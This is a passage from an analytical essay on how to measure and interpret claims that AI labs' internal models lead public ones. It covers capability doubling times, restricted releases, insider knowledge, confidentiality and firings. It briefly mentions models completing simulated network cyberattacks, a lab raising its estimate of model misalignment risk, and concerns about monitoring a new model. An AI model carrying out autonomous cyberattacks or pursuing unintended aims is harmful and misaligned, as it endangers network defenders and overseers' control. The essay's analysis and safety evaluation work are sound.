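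### Five choices

A lab has several internal systems at any one time. These may include a half-trained checkpoint and a finished model that staff use every day, and the lab can run either with a much larger inference budget than most customers would pay for. Their capabilities can differ greatly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, where a model that already has a foothold must carry out a long cyberattack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The newer one completed an attack on a network called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, including the older checkpoint. Because both checkpoints had the same name, two people could honestly have disagreed about what Mythos Preview could do.

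The inference budget mattered too. AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task in its standard tests, but it allowed up to 100 million on the simulated networks and thought performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. A result with a very large budget shows a real ability, but it is evidence of a better model only if the public model had the same budget.

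The speakers in the earlier sections also used different public models for comparison. Mira Murati compared OpenAI's internal models with what people could use for free, Sam Altman with the best model OpenAI sold, and Mark Chen with a rival's model. Altman's comparison is the right one for judging what OpenAI's customers are missing, but the best model from any company matters more for judging what a member of the public could do.

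A lead could be measured from the end of training, from first internal use or from the first recorded result. The end of training is hard to date, since training and testing alternate. First internal use is easier to date, and companies sometimes disclose it. A recorded result can give the earliest date if it comes from a checkpoint, but a result from an outside test may give a date that is too late. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come significantly later. A delay of that length is a serious error when the lead is only six weeks.

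The choice of task matters because models are much better at some things than others. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) reported that models could handle mathematics and software tasks of about the same length, but that the tasks they could do by looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. So there is little reason to expect an internal model to be equally far ahead on every kind of task.

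The last choice, whether restricted release counts as public, can move the end of the lead by months.

### One model with three leads

Suppose a company has the following year. The events are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Researchers run an early checkpoint with a huge inference budget, and it solves mathematics problems that no public model can solve |
| 1 June | All the company's engineers get the finished model and use it for coding |
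| 1 July | Twenty selected partners get the model |
| 1 September | The company starts selling the model to anyone |
| 1 October | The company adds the model to its free service |

Suppose also that the finished model can solve the February problems on an ordinary budget and that no other company releases anything as good before October.

An employee who manages the partners can truthfully say that the model was one month ahead, counting from the engineers' first use to the restricted release. An engineer can say three months, counting to the general sale instead. A researcher interested in mathematics and in users who don't pay can say eight months, counting from the February result to the free release. If a rival had begun selling an equally good coding model in May, the company would have had no lead over the public in coding, though it might still have had one in mathematics.

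The engineer's three months is probably the best default. It relies on two dates a company can document and compares the same model at ordinary settings. The researcher's start date is more useful for a dangerous ability, because a lab has to guard against theft or misuse from the day the ability exists, even if only a few researchers know how to make the model show it.

All three employees are looking back, however. On 1 August the engineer could only have said "two months so far", because anything more would have been a forecast of the release date. A speaker can avoid forecasting by saying how long ago the lab had what the public has now, but this number changes with the release cycle. Suppose that a lab's best checkpoint improves steadily, that each model is three months old when the public gets it, and that a new one comes out every four months, the average interval Goldstein gives.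 The public is three months behind the lab just after a release and seven months behind just before the next one, even though the lab hasn't changed how it works.

### From months to capability

To turn a time lead into a capability lead, one has to know how quickly ability is growing. If ability on some scale doubles every D months, a lead of L months contains L/D doublings, so the internal model is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). For the three leads in the invented example, this gives:

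| Time lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.68 | 2.83 |
| 8 months | 2.21 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

The formula can also convert a factor into a time lead, which equals D times the base-2 logarithm of the factor. If "far more powerful" meant ten times better, the lead would be about 13 months with a four-month doubling time, but under 7 months with a two-month one.

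The formula needs a scale on which doubling makes sense. The usual one is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would. If the best public model had a horizon of one hour, an internal model three months ahead would have a horizon of 81 minutes with a seven-month doubling time, 101 minutes with a four-month one and 170 minutes with a two-month one.

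#### How fast models are improving

The doubling time depends on the period measured. On METR's tasks, the frontier horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223), but every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives both figures and uses the shorter one because it better covers the years in which AI has been applied to research. METR (2026) rounds the longer one to seven months. The shorter one is a little over four months, close to the four that Anthropic gave for the tasks its models could reliably complete.

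Cybersecurity has followed a similar pattern. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI did not know whether their results reflected a faster trend or a one-time jump.

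Nobody seems to have measured a two-month doubling time directly, but roughly that figure can be derived from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Halving the earlier doubling time of 131 days gives a little over two months. A three-month lead would then be a factor of about 2.6, or 1.9 to 4.2 across METR's interval.

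I would not rely heavily on this figure, because it mixes two scales. The 131 days come from METR's tasks, and the speed-up comes from a different index. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Epoch AI, a research group, produces the index by combining results from many tests into one score per model. It found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it analysed as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. By this measure, OpenAI's six months with GPT-4, which came before the change, equal a little more than three months of progress at the later pace.

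The 2^(L/D) formula does not apply to Epoch's index, which has no meaningful zero. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one can subtract scores but not meaningfully divide them. Between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.3) and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 (154.0), the best public score rose by about 1.4 points a month. That rate gives a rough estimate of the lead Mark Chen was claiming when he said that OpenAI's internal models matched Gemini 3. OpenAI's highest-scoring public model in Epoch's table at that time, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.3. A model equal to Gemini 3 Pro would have scored 3.7 points higher, a lead of a bit under three months. But the confidence intervals for the two public models overlap, so the difference may have been much smaller.

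#### How far to trust the conversion

Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and said its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of two is four months of progress, which is longer than many leads insiders claim. Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise because they tend to succeed and fail together. Even so, METR thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best, and a 20% gap is about one month's lead at that rate.

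The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, a three-month lead means a time horizon 1.68 times as long, and a 10% error in the doubling time would put that factor between 1.60 and 1.78.

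A more basic problem is that multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always require the same improvement in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An increase by a factor of 1.68 could be trivial or substantial, depending on the range.

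The scale also stops being reliable at the level the strongest internal models have likely reached. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI's longest cyber task is 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that capabilities were becoming harder to measure even for public models. If the best public model is already near the top of the scale, a test can't show whether an unreleased one is slightly or vastly better.

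Finally, progress in ordinary work may be slower than progress on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. If this gap were the same for the internal and the public model, it would cancel out when measuring the lead. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. If so, the horizon takes longer to double in real work, and a three-month lead amounts to fewer doublings there than on METR's tasks.

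### Brand and Andriushchenko on months

Two researchers disagreed in September 2026 about which unit to use. Florian Brand, who discusses open models on the Interconnects podcast, put the lag between internal and public models at two to six weeks for updates and one to three months for new base models. Maksym Andriushchenko replied that capability counts rather than months. He is a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and led the chapter on current and future capabilities in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

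Brand was right to separate updates from new base models. An update is further training of a model that the company already knows how to serve and has tested for dangerous abilities, so it can presumably be released sooner. A new base model is also more likely to surprise its makers, so they have reason to take longer over it. A single average would obscure the lead for new base models, which matters most.

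With a four-month doubling time, Brand's lag of two to six weeks corresponds to a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and his one to three months for base models corresponds to about 1.2 to 1.7. With a two-month doubling time, a three-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2.8. The same lag can therefore become more worrying as the doubling time shortens, which supports Andriushchenko's point.

Average growth can also be a poor guide to a particular ability. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview from the same development effort, and only the newer one could complete the attack on Cooling Tower. A few weeks' lead that includes a new ability like that matters more to someone defending a network than several months of gradual improvement in drafting emails.

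But months still matter for some decisions. A hospital that has to repair its software before attackers get a better model needs to know how much time it has, which a capability score doesn't measure. A useful claim would therefore include both how long it will be until the public has an equal model and what the internal model can do in the meantime that public ones can't.

### Does restricted release count as public?

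Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on what counts as public. Goldstein writes that Anthropic "withheld the release" of the model in April 2026. Yet on 8 May, when only selected organisations could use it, METR added it to a page of measurements for "public frontier language models". Both descriptions are reasonable, since Anthropic had announced the model and outsiders had tested it, but ordinary customers could not buy it.

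Someone who used METR's page to track the capabilities available to the public would have included Mythos Preview at least a month too early. Epoch's table avoids this kind of mistake by using separate labels for models that are available through a programming interface, free to download or unreleased.

A restricted release should not count as the end of the time lead, because a public model is one that anyone can use. But it does let outsiders check some of the company's claims, so the lead is no longer secret, and the chosen partners may have no lag. If those partners are repairing software that everyone relies on, the public benefits even though it can't use the model. If they compete with firms that were not chosen, those firms are at a disadvantage that a single figure for "the public" would miss. It is best to give two dates, one for the first outside access and one for general release.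 For Mythos Preview, the first outside access came six weeks after Anthropic's staff got the model, and the general release of its successor came after fifteen weeks.

### Two versions of o3

OpenAI showed results from o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a model of that name on 16 April 2025. Going by the name, the lead from first result to release was just under four months.

But the two models were different. The December version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation, and 87.5% with roughly 170 times as much computing. The foundation tested the released o3 in April, and it scored 53% on its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that this was not the model the foundation had tested in December. OpenAI had also trained the December version on some of the test's public practice puzzles, which may explain part of its high score.

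The o3 preview and the o3 released in April share a name but are not equal, so the release did not end the lead on ARC-AGI. It may well have ended the lead for everyday work, since OpenAI had spent the intervening months turning o3 into a product, and the released version could have been better than the preview at tasks customers care about. Anyone who cites o3 as an example of a four-month lead should say whether they mean on ARC-AGI or in everyday work.

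The capability lead in December 2024 is just as hard to measure, because Epoch's table has no entry for the preview OpenAI had that month. The table lists o1, released in December, at 142.3 and the April version of o3 at 146.8. The difference is 4.5 points, or about three months of progress at the average pace since April 2024. But this is the gap between two public models, and the preview could have been better or worse than the model OpenAI later sold.

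### A withdrawal by government order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models. Backlist's *U.S. export control directive blocks Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos for foreign nationals* (2026) identifies them as Fable and Mythos. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days at that point. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

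Fable 5 was not public for the next nineteen days. Anthropic's capability lead over its own public models therefore jumped on 12 June and fell back on 1 July, although its best model's capabilities had not changed. The lead over all public models probably grew by less, because other companies' models were still available. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, had completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10.

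The withdrawal's effect on the time lead depends on whether the count stops permanently at the first general release. If it does, the lead stayed at fifteen weeks. If the count resumes when the model is withdrawn, it ended on 1 July at eighteen weeks. The first method is better for studying how quickly a company releases its models, because it excludes time when a government's decision kept the model from the public. Judging what the public can do on a particular day requires including that time.

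The order may also have affected people inside the company. Backlist links to a report that the ban included "foreign persons within the country", and to a post warning that OpenAI researchers on visas might lose access to internal models in the following months. If such a ban applied to a lab's own staff, some employees could use no better models than the public could, while their colleagues would still have access to the internal ones.

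## What do insiders know, and what may they say?

Even without a government order, a lab's employees do not all have access to the same models. Most of Anthropic's staff got the internal "Model 4" only in late September 2026, and the July 2025 olympiad result surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers. The value of a claim about the lead therefore depends partly on what the speaker had seen and partly on what they were free to say, which is often much less.

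### What an employee can see

Labs limit sensitive information to the staff who need it, a practice called compartmentalisation. This makes leaks and theft harder, but an engineer may know one project in detail and the others only by hearsay. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outside researcher doesn't. The employee might still not know that the company's best model exists.

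Compartmentalisation weakens denials more than boasts, because an employee who has used a much stronger model knows that it exists, while one who has never seen such a model can't be sure that no other team has one. A denial is therefore stronger evidence from a chief technology officer, as Mira Murati was, than from a researcher on one project. A boast can still be wrong if the speaker is repeating office talk about a model that he or she has not tried.

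Employees know about other companies mostly through rumour. The rumours can be good, and Buck often hears about one lab from friends at another, but they can also be wrong. He has heard that when OpenAI was secretly training models to reason at length before answering, it wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method. So Murati's and Miles Brundage's remarks about "the labs" in general are mainly evidence about OpenAI.

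What people know about a lab's models soon goes out of date after they leave. If a company releases a new model every four months, someone who left a year ago has missed three. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in 2024, so neither has first-hand knowledge of the models the company was using in November 2026. They may still hear about those models from friends there, but that information is second-hand.

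### Shlegeris's crystal ball

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who drafted the post that Anders edited, made the best-known attempt to put a number on inside knowledge. He compares having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months later with joining a company like OpenAI or Anthropic and seeing the private information that an employee normally sees. He estimates that the two would be equally useful to him in helping AI to go well if *n* were the 2.5 months already mentioned. He reports that the median view among the company staff he asked was similar, but he does not say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey.

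The figure is for someone who already hears a lot. Shlegeris talks to researchers at the frontier labs all the time. Those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally let slip what seem to be important secrets. His crystal ball also shows future rumours, not just future publications. Working inside a lab would presumably give a larger advantage to someone who only reads the news.

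Shlegeris measures useful information, not the capability of models. He considers three kinds and thinks the most important is knowledge about safety work and the company itself, such as how a lab trains a model's character and whether its leaders would make good decisions under pressure. He ranks knowledge of what new models can do second and technical secrets last, though he names some secrets that mattered. These include the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them.

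A lab can close the information gap about a model without releasing it. Shlegeris gives the example of Mythos, whose test results Anthropic published within weeks of its staff getting the model. Outsiders then had a fair idea of what Mythos could do, but the general public still had to wait nine weeks for Fable 5. An information gap can also remain after a release, because an employee may learn something valuable about how the company tests for deception from a model that is already on sale. The 2.5 months could therefore be right even if the time lead is much shorter or much longer.

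Shlegeris thought in May 2026 that AI companies' staff were not learning about capabilities, specifically, much sooner than outsiders. OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but he believed competition had since made such delays too damaging.

He also gives examples of insiders being surprised. ChatGPT's success in 2022 seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was much better than most people, including employees of American labs, had expected. People who had worked with ChatGPT for months did not foresee how the public would react to it, so an insider who sincerely says an unreleased model is nothing special may be wrong about how it will look to everyone else.

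#### Objections from readers

Readers of the post by Buck and Anders raised several objections. One thought that reading a lab's secrets is worth less than running experiments there, because people learn more from testing their own ideas. Another, who seemed to know the labs from the inside, wrote that some staff work on ideas years before the company knows whether they will succeed, and that these ideas, though many fail, are still a better guide to the future than posts on social media. Both comments suggest that 2.5 months is too low. However, another reader argued that working at a company can make people understand less, because staff who are sure their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it.

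The most technical dispute was about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Shlegeris had argued that labs can't have many important secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind. One reader had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from outside researchers, and wondered whether open developers were catching up largely by training on closed models' outputs. Another disagreed that the gap was small, because open developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and may do less to keep test questions out of their training data. If these readers are right, the small gap on benchmarks is poor evidence that insiders know little.

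The estimate's age is a larger problem for anyone using it now. Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink at first and then grow, perhaps greatly, once a company's AI was speeding up its own research and the company felt safe enough to delay releases. He also noted that a month of inside information covers more progress when the field is moving faster. Given the speed-up that METR found in October, the same 2.5 months would be a larger advantage by the end of the year.

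### What contracts forbid

Two kinds of agreement limit what an insider may say. Confidentiality agreements forbid revealing the company's private information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Confidentiality matters more for claims about the lead, because a statement like "Our internal model is six months ahead" is hardly a criticism but reveals something a company would keep private.

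A dispute at OpenAI in May 2024 drew more attention to non-disparagement agreements. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising it for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. According to Futurism, those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

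Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. Business Insider described a follow-up in Vox that cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, which gave that company very broad powers. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from the old ones, though they would still have to keep the company's secrets.

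On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and only weak obligations to share it. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws helped little, in their view, because those laws cover illegal acts and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They accepted that trade secrets need protection, but asked companies to let staff raise such risks anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed.

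The letter contained few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying newspaper interview. He said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories' agreements may have kept them from saying more, or they may have had little more to tell, and readers could not know which. OpenAI answered that it welcomed rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

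A company can also restrain its staff without invoking a contract. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). People whose job is to protect the company's reputation have therefore often approved what current employees publish under their own names.

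California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now gives insiders some protection. It bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law itself, to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. It also requires companies to report to the state on risks from their internal models. But SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer who tells a journalist that the internal model is six months ahead, because that is not reporting a catastrophic danger to an authority.

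### Dismissals over leaks

OpenAI has also dismissed people over what they shared. In April 2024, it reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. By his account, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage. He said the leak was a planning document he had shown to three outside researchers for comment, and the confidential part, according to the company, was a line about preparing for AGI by 2027 or 2028. If that is accurate, OpenAI treated even a rough date for a future model as confidential.

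On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information.

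The three replied a week later with a public letter and separate posts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, only in conversation, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three denied leaking concerns about monitoring the new Astra model to The Information, a news site that published an article on the subject on 1 September.

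OpenAI disputed this and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the company punished a serious breach or used its rules as a pretext.

The effect on other employees may be much the same in either case. The three wrote that current staff were "afraid to speak", and a cautious person will avoid saying anything that might break a rule that can apparently be used against someone whose job was to brief an outside auditor. Mills's Axios article, which appeared less than two months later, shows that some people kept talking to reporters, but they did so anonymously.

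### Secrets the government wants kept

Since the summer of 2026, some information about unreleased models has also been secret for national security reasons. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, says that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

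VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also reported progress, though less, and that the secret was kept for months. The companies believed they plausibly could break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping service, was alarmed, partly because China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down.

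Reuters reported on 7 December that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The Jerusalem Post's version of the report, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two anonymous sources who said the agency was considering further rules. These might require people in the industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and let the NSA see important findings first. Altman said it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when".

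An outsider would need the dates of discovery to work out a time lead. The companies may have good reasons to withhold them, since a thief or a foreign government could learn something from how quickly the work went. But without the dates, nobody can use two of the labs' confirmation of an important finding by their unreleased models to measure how far ahead those models are.

Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that, before the companies said anything, rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, which protects much of the internet's traffic. The rumour was exaggerated, but it was closer to the truth than assuming that nothing had happened.

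### What reaches the public

Under these limits, insiders can make vague statements more easily than specific ones. A company can approve a general remark by one of its leaders, and an employee can make a vague one anonymously with little risk. Naming the model, the test and the date is much riskier. It gives rivals useful information and plainly breaches confidentiality, and only a few people may have known all three facts, so the company can work out who talked. Of the claims of a large lead described earlier, only two gave a number of months, and both were forecasts of future releases.

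Vagueness is therefore weak evidence against a claim, since under these rules both true and false claims would be vague. But readers can't put much trust in a vague claim either, because nobody can check it. Precise information does sometimes appear, usually from the company and after the fact. For example, when Anthropic was ready to announce Mythos Preview, it disclosed the date its staff had got the model.

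Leaks also over-represent the people with the strongest views. Suppose that 1,000 employees have used a lab's internal model, and that 50 of them think it is far ahead while 950 think it is slightly ahead. If the 50 are alarmed, they have more reason to risk their jobs by talking to a reporter. If one in ten of them talks and only one in 500 of the others does, the reporter will hear "far ahead" from five people and "slightly ahead" from about two. As in this invented example, most of a reporter's sources could honestly hold a view that only 5% of the staff share. The company also chooses which statements to approve, so those are a selected sample too.

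### What silence shows

The labs usually say nothing about their lead. Two economists, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), gave a reason to infer something from silence. Suppose sellers know how good their products are and can prove it at no cost. They may keep quiet but can't lie, and buyers know all this. The seller of the best product will offer proof, because buyers would otherwise assume that it was average. Buyers then expect less of the sellers who are still silent, so the second-best seller gains by offering proof too, and then the third. This process, which economists call "unravelling", continues until only the worst seller has no reason to speak, and buyers take silence as a sign of the worst product.

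Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed why it can fail. Investors often do not know whether a company's managers have any information to disclose, so managers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for managers with no news. The same reasoning applies if the audience knows that a speaker has information but can't tell whether the speaker is free to reveal it.

A simple version shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a lab's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, that the lab wants investors to think it is long, and that a share *q* of labs can't speak whatever their lead is. A lab that can speak will do so only if its lead is longer than investors assume a silent lab's to be. Call that assumed lead *t*, as a fraction of the 12 months. The silent labs are then the share *q* that can't speak, whose average is 1/2, and a share (1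 − *q*)*t* that could speak but have leads below *t*, whose average is *t*/2. Investors are right on average when

*t* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*],

which gives *t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). If the lab is instead trying to convince a regulator that its lead is short, the result is the mirror image.

| Labs that can't speak | Investor's estimate of a silent lab's lead | Regulator's estimate of a silent lab's lead |
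|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 12 months |
| 4% | 2 months | 10 months |
| 25% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 5.8 months | 6.2 months |

Someone with no information would guess that internal models lead public ones by six months. Labs' silence would reveal the actual lead if all of them were free to speak, but it shifts that estimate by only a month if half are not.

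The frontier labs are probably near the bottom of the table. A lab may have promised the government not to discuss a finding, or may not yet have tested its newest checkpoint well enough to know how good it is. Individual employees are even less free to speak. It is also unclear what a lab would count as bad news, since a long lead may please investors but worry regulators. Finally, Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers can prove what they say. A lab that announces a six-month lead has not proved it unless it lets someone outside test the model.

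Readers can learn more from a company's silence when it stops reporting something it used to report. If Anthropic's next risk report left out the comparison between its internal models and earlier ones, readers could reasonably ask why. But to interpret the omission, they would need to know that the company was still as free to speak as before. They could not assume this, because VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models while keeping this form of regulation quiet.

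When the companies replied to Mills on 24 November, they neither confirmed nor denied a large lead. They had good reason to avoid the subject whether the general lead was six weeks or six months. By then Anthropic had reportedly paused its cryptography research, and both companies were consulting the government about what to disclose. Denying a large lead would have been awkward if their unreleased models had already found weaknesses in the internet's encryption, and confirming one would have invited questions they had agreed not to answer.

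## How do the speakers' interests affect the weight of a claim?

Insiders who are free to talk about the lead usually stand to gain or lose from what listeners believe. A company whose internal models seem far ahead of its public ones can attract investors, recruits and customers, and someone who wants regulation can argue that the unreleased models make it urgent. If the lead seems small, the company is less likely to worry regulators or be accused of secrecy. Most of the speakers described earlier had at least one of these motives, and some had reasons both to make the lead seem large and to make it seem small.

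### Why a speaker might exaggerate the lead

Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI had better models but too few chips to offer them could help him raise money for data centres. Investors who believed it would expect new chips to lead to better products almost immediately. Mark Chen was probably thinking more about customers. Google had just released Gemini 3, and a customer who expects OpenAI to catch up soon has less reason to switch.

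Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen partners, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, thought the project was responsible and also very good for the company's brand, according to Fortune (2026). That benefit depends on outsiders believing that the model is unusually capable.

A reputation for taking danger seriously also helps with hiring. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, similarly observes that a sense of doom attracts talent to Anthropic, though it sometimes drives people away later. This gives the company a reason to talk about danger rather than about how far its internal models lead its public ones, but it would be hard to sound worried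 about unreleased models while describing them as unremarkable.

Insiders can also cite internal models to argue for regulation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September 2026 OpenAI post that "internal results" made him strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He called for extreme caution and broader intervention. Pachocki did not say how far ahead the internal models were, but his argument is more persuasive to readers who assume he has seen something they haven't.

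### Why a speaker might play it down

Mira Murati's 2024 claim that OpenAI's internal models were only slightly ahead of its public ones made the company look open. If she had described a large lead, people would have asked why OpenAI had told them so little, and regulators would have had a reason to ask for access.

Anthropic had a similar reason to sound calm about Model 2 in August 2026. According to Axios, in the risk report that disclosed the model, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also reported signs that models were speeding up AI research. Readers might have connected these changes with a secret and more powerful model, so Anthropic had an interest in describing Model 2 as part of its "standard R&D process", though that description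 may also have been accurate.

Companies also don't want customers to postpone buying. Business writers call this the Osborne effect, after a computer maker whose sales reportedly collapsed in 1983 because it talked about its next machine too early. The effect is probably weaker for a monthly subscription than for a computer, but a large business choosing an AI supplier for the next year might well wait. When Alexander Wei and Altman announced the olympiad result, they said that nothing as good at mathematics would be on sale for months, so OpenAI could impress investors and recruits without giving customers much reason to wait.

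### Staff with fears and staff with shares

Employees' interests can differ from their company's. Someone who thinks the company is moving too fast has a reason to stress how powerful its models are, because alarm may slow it down. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

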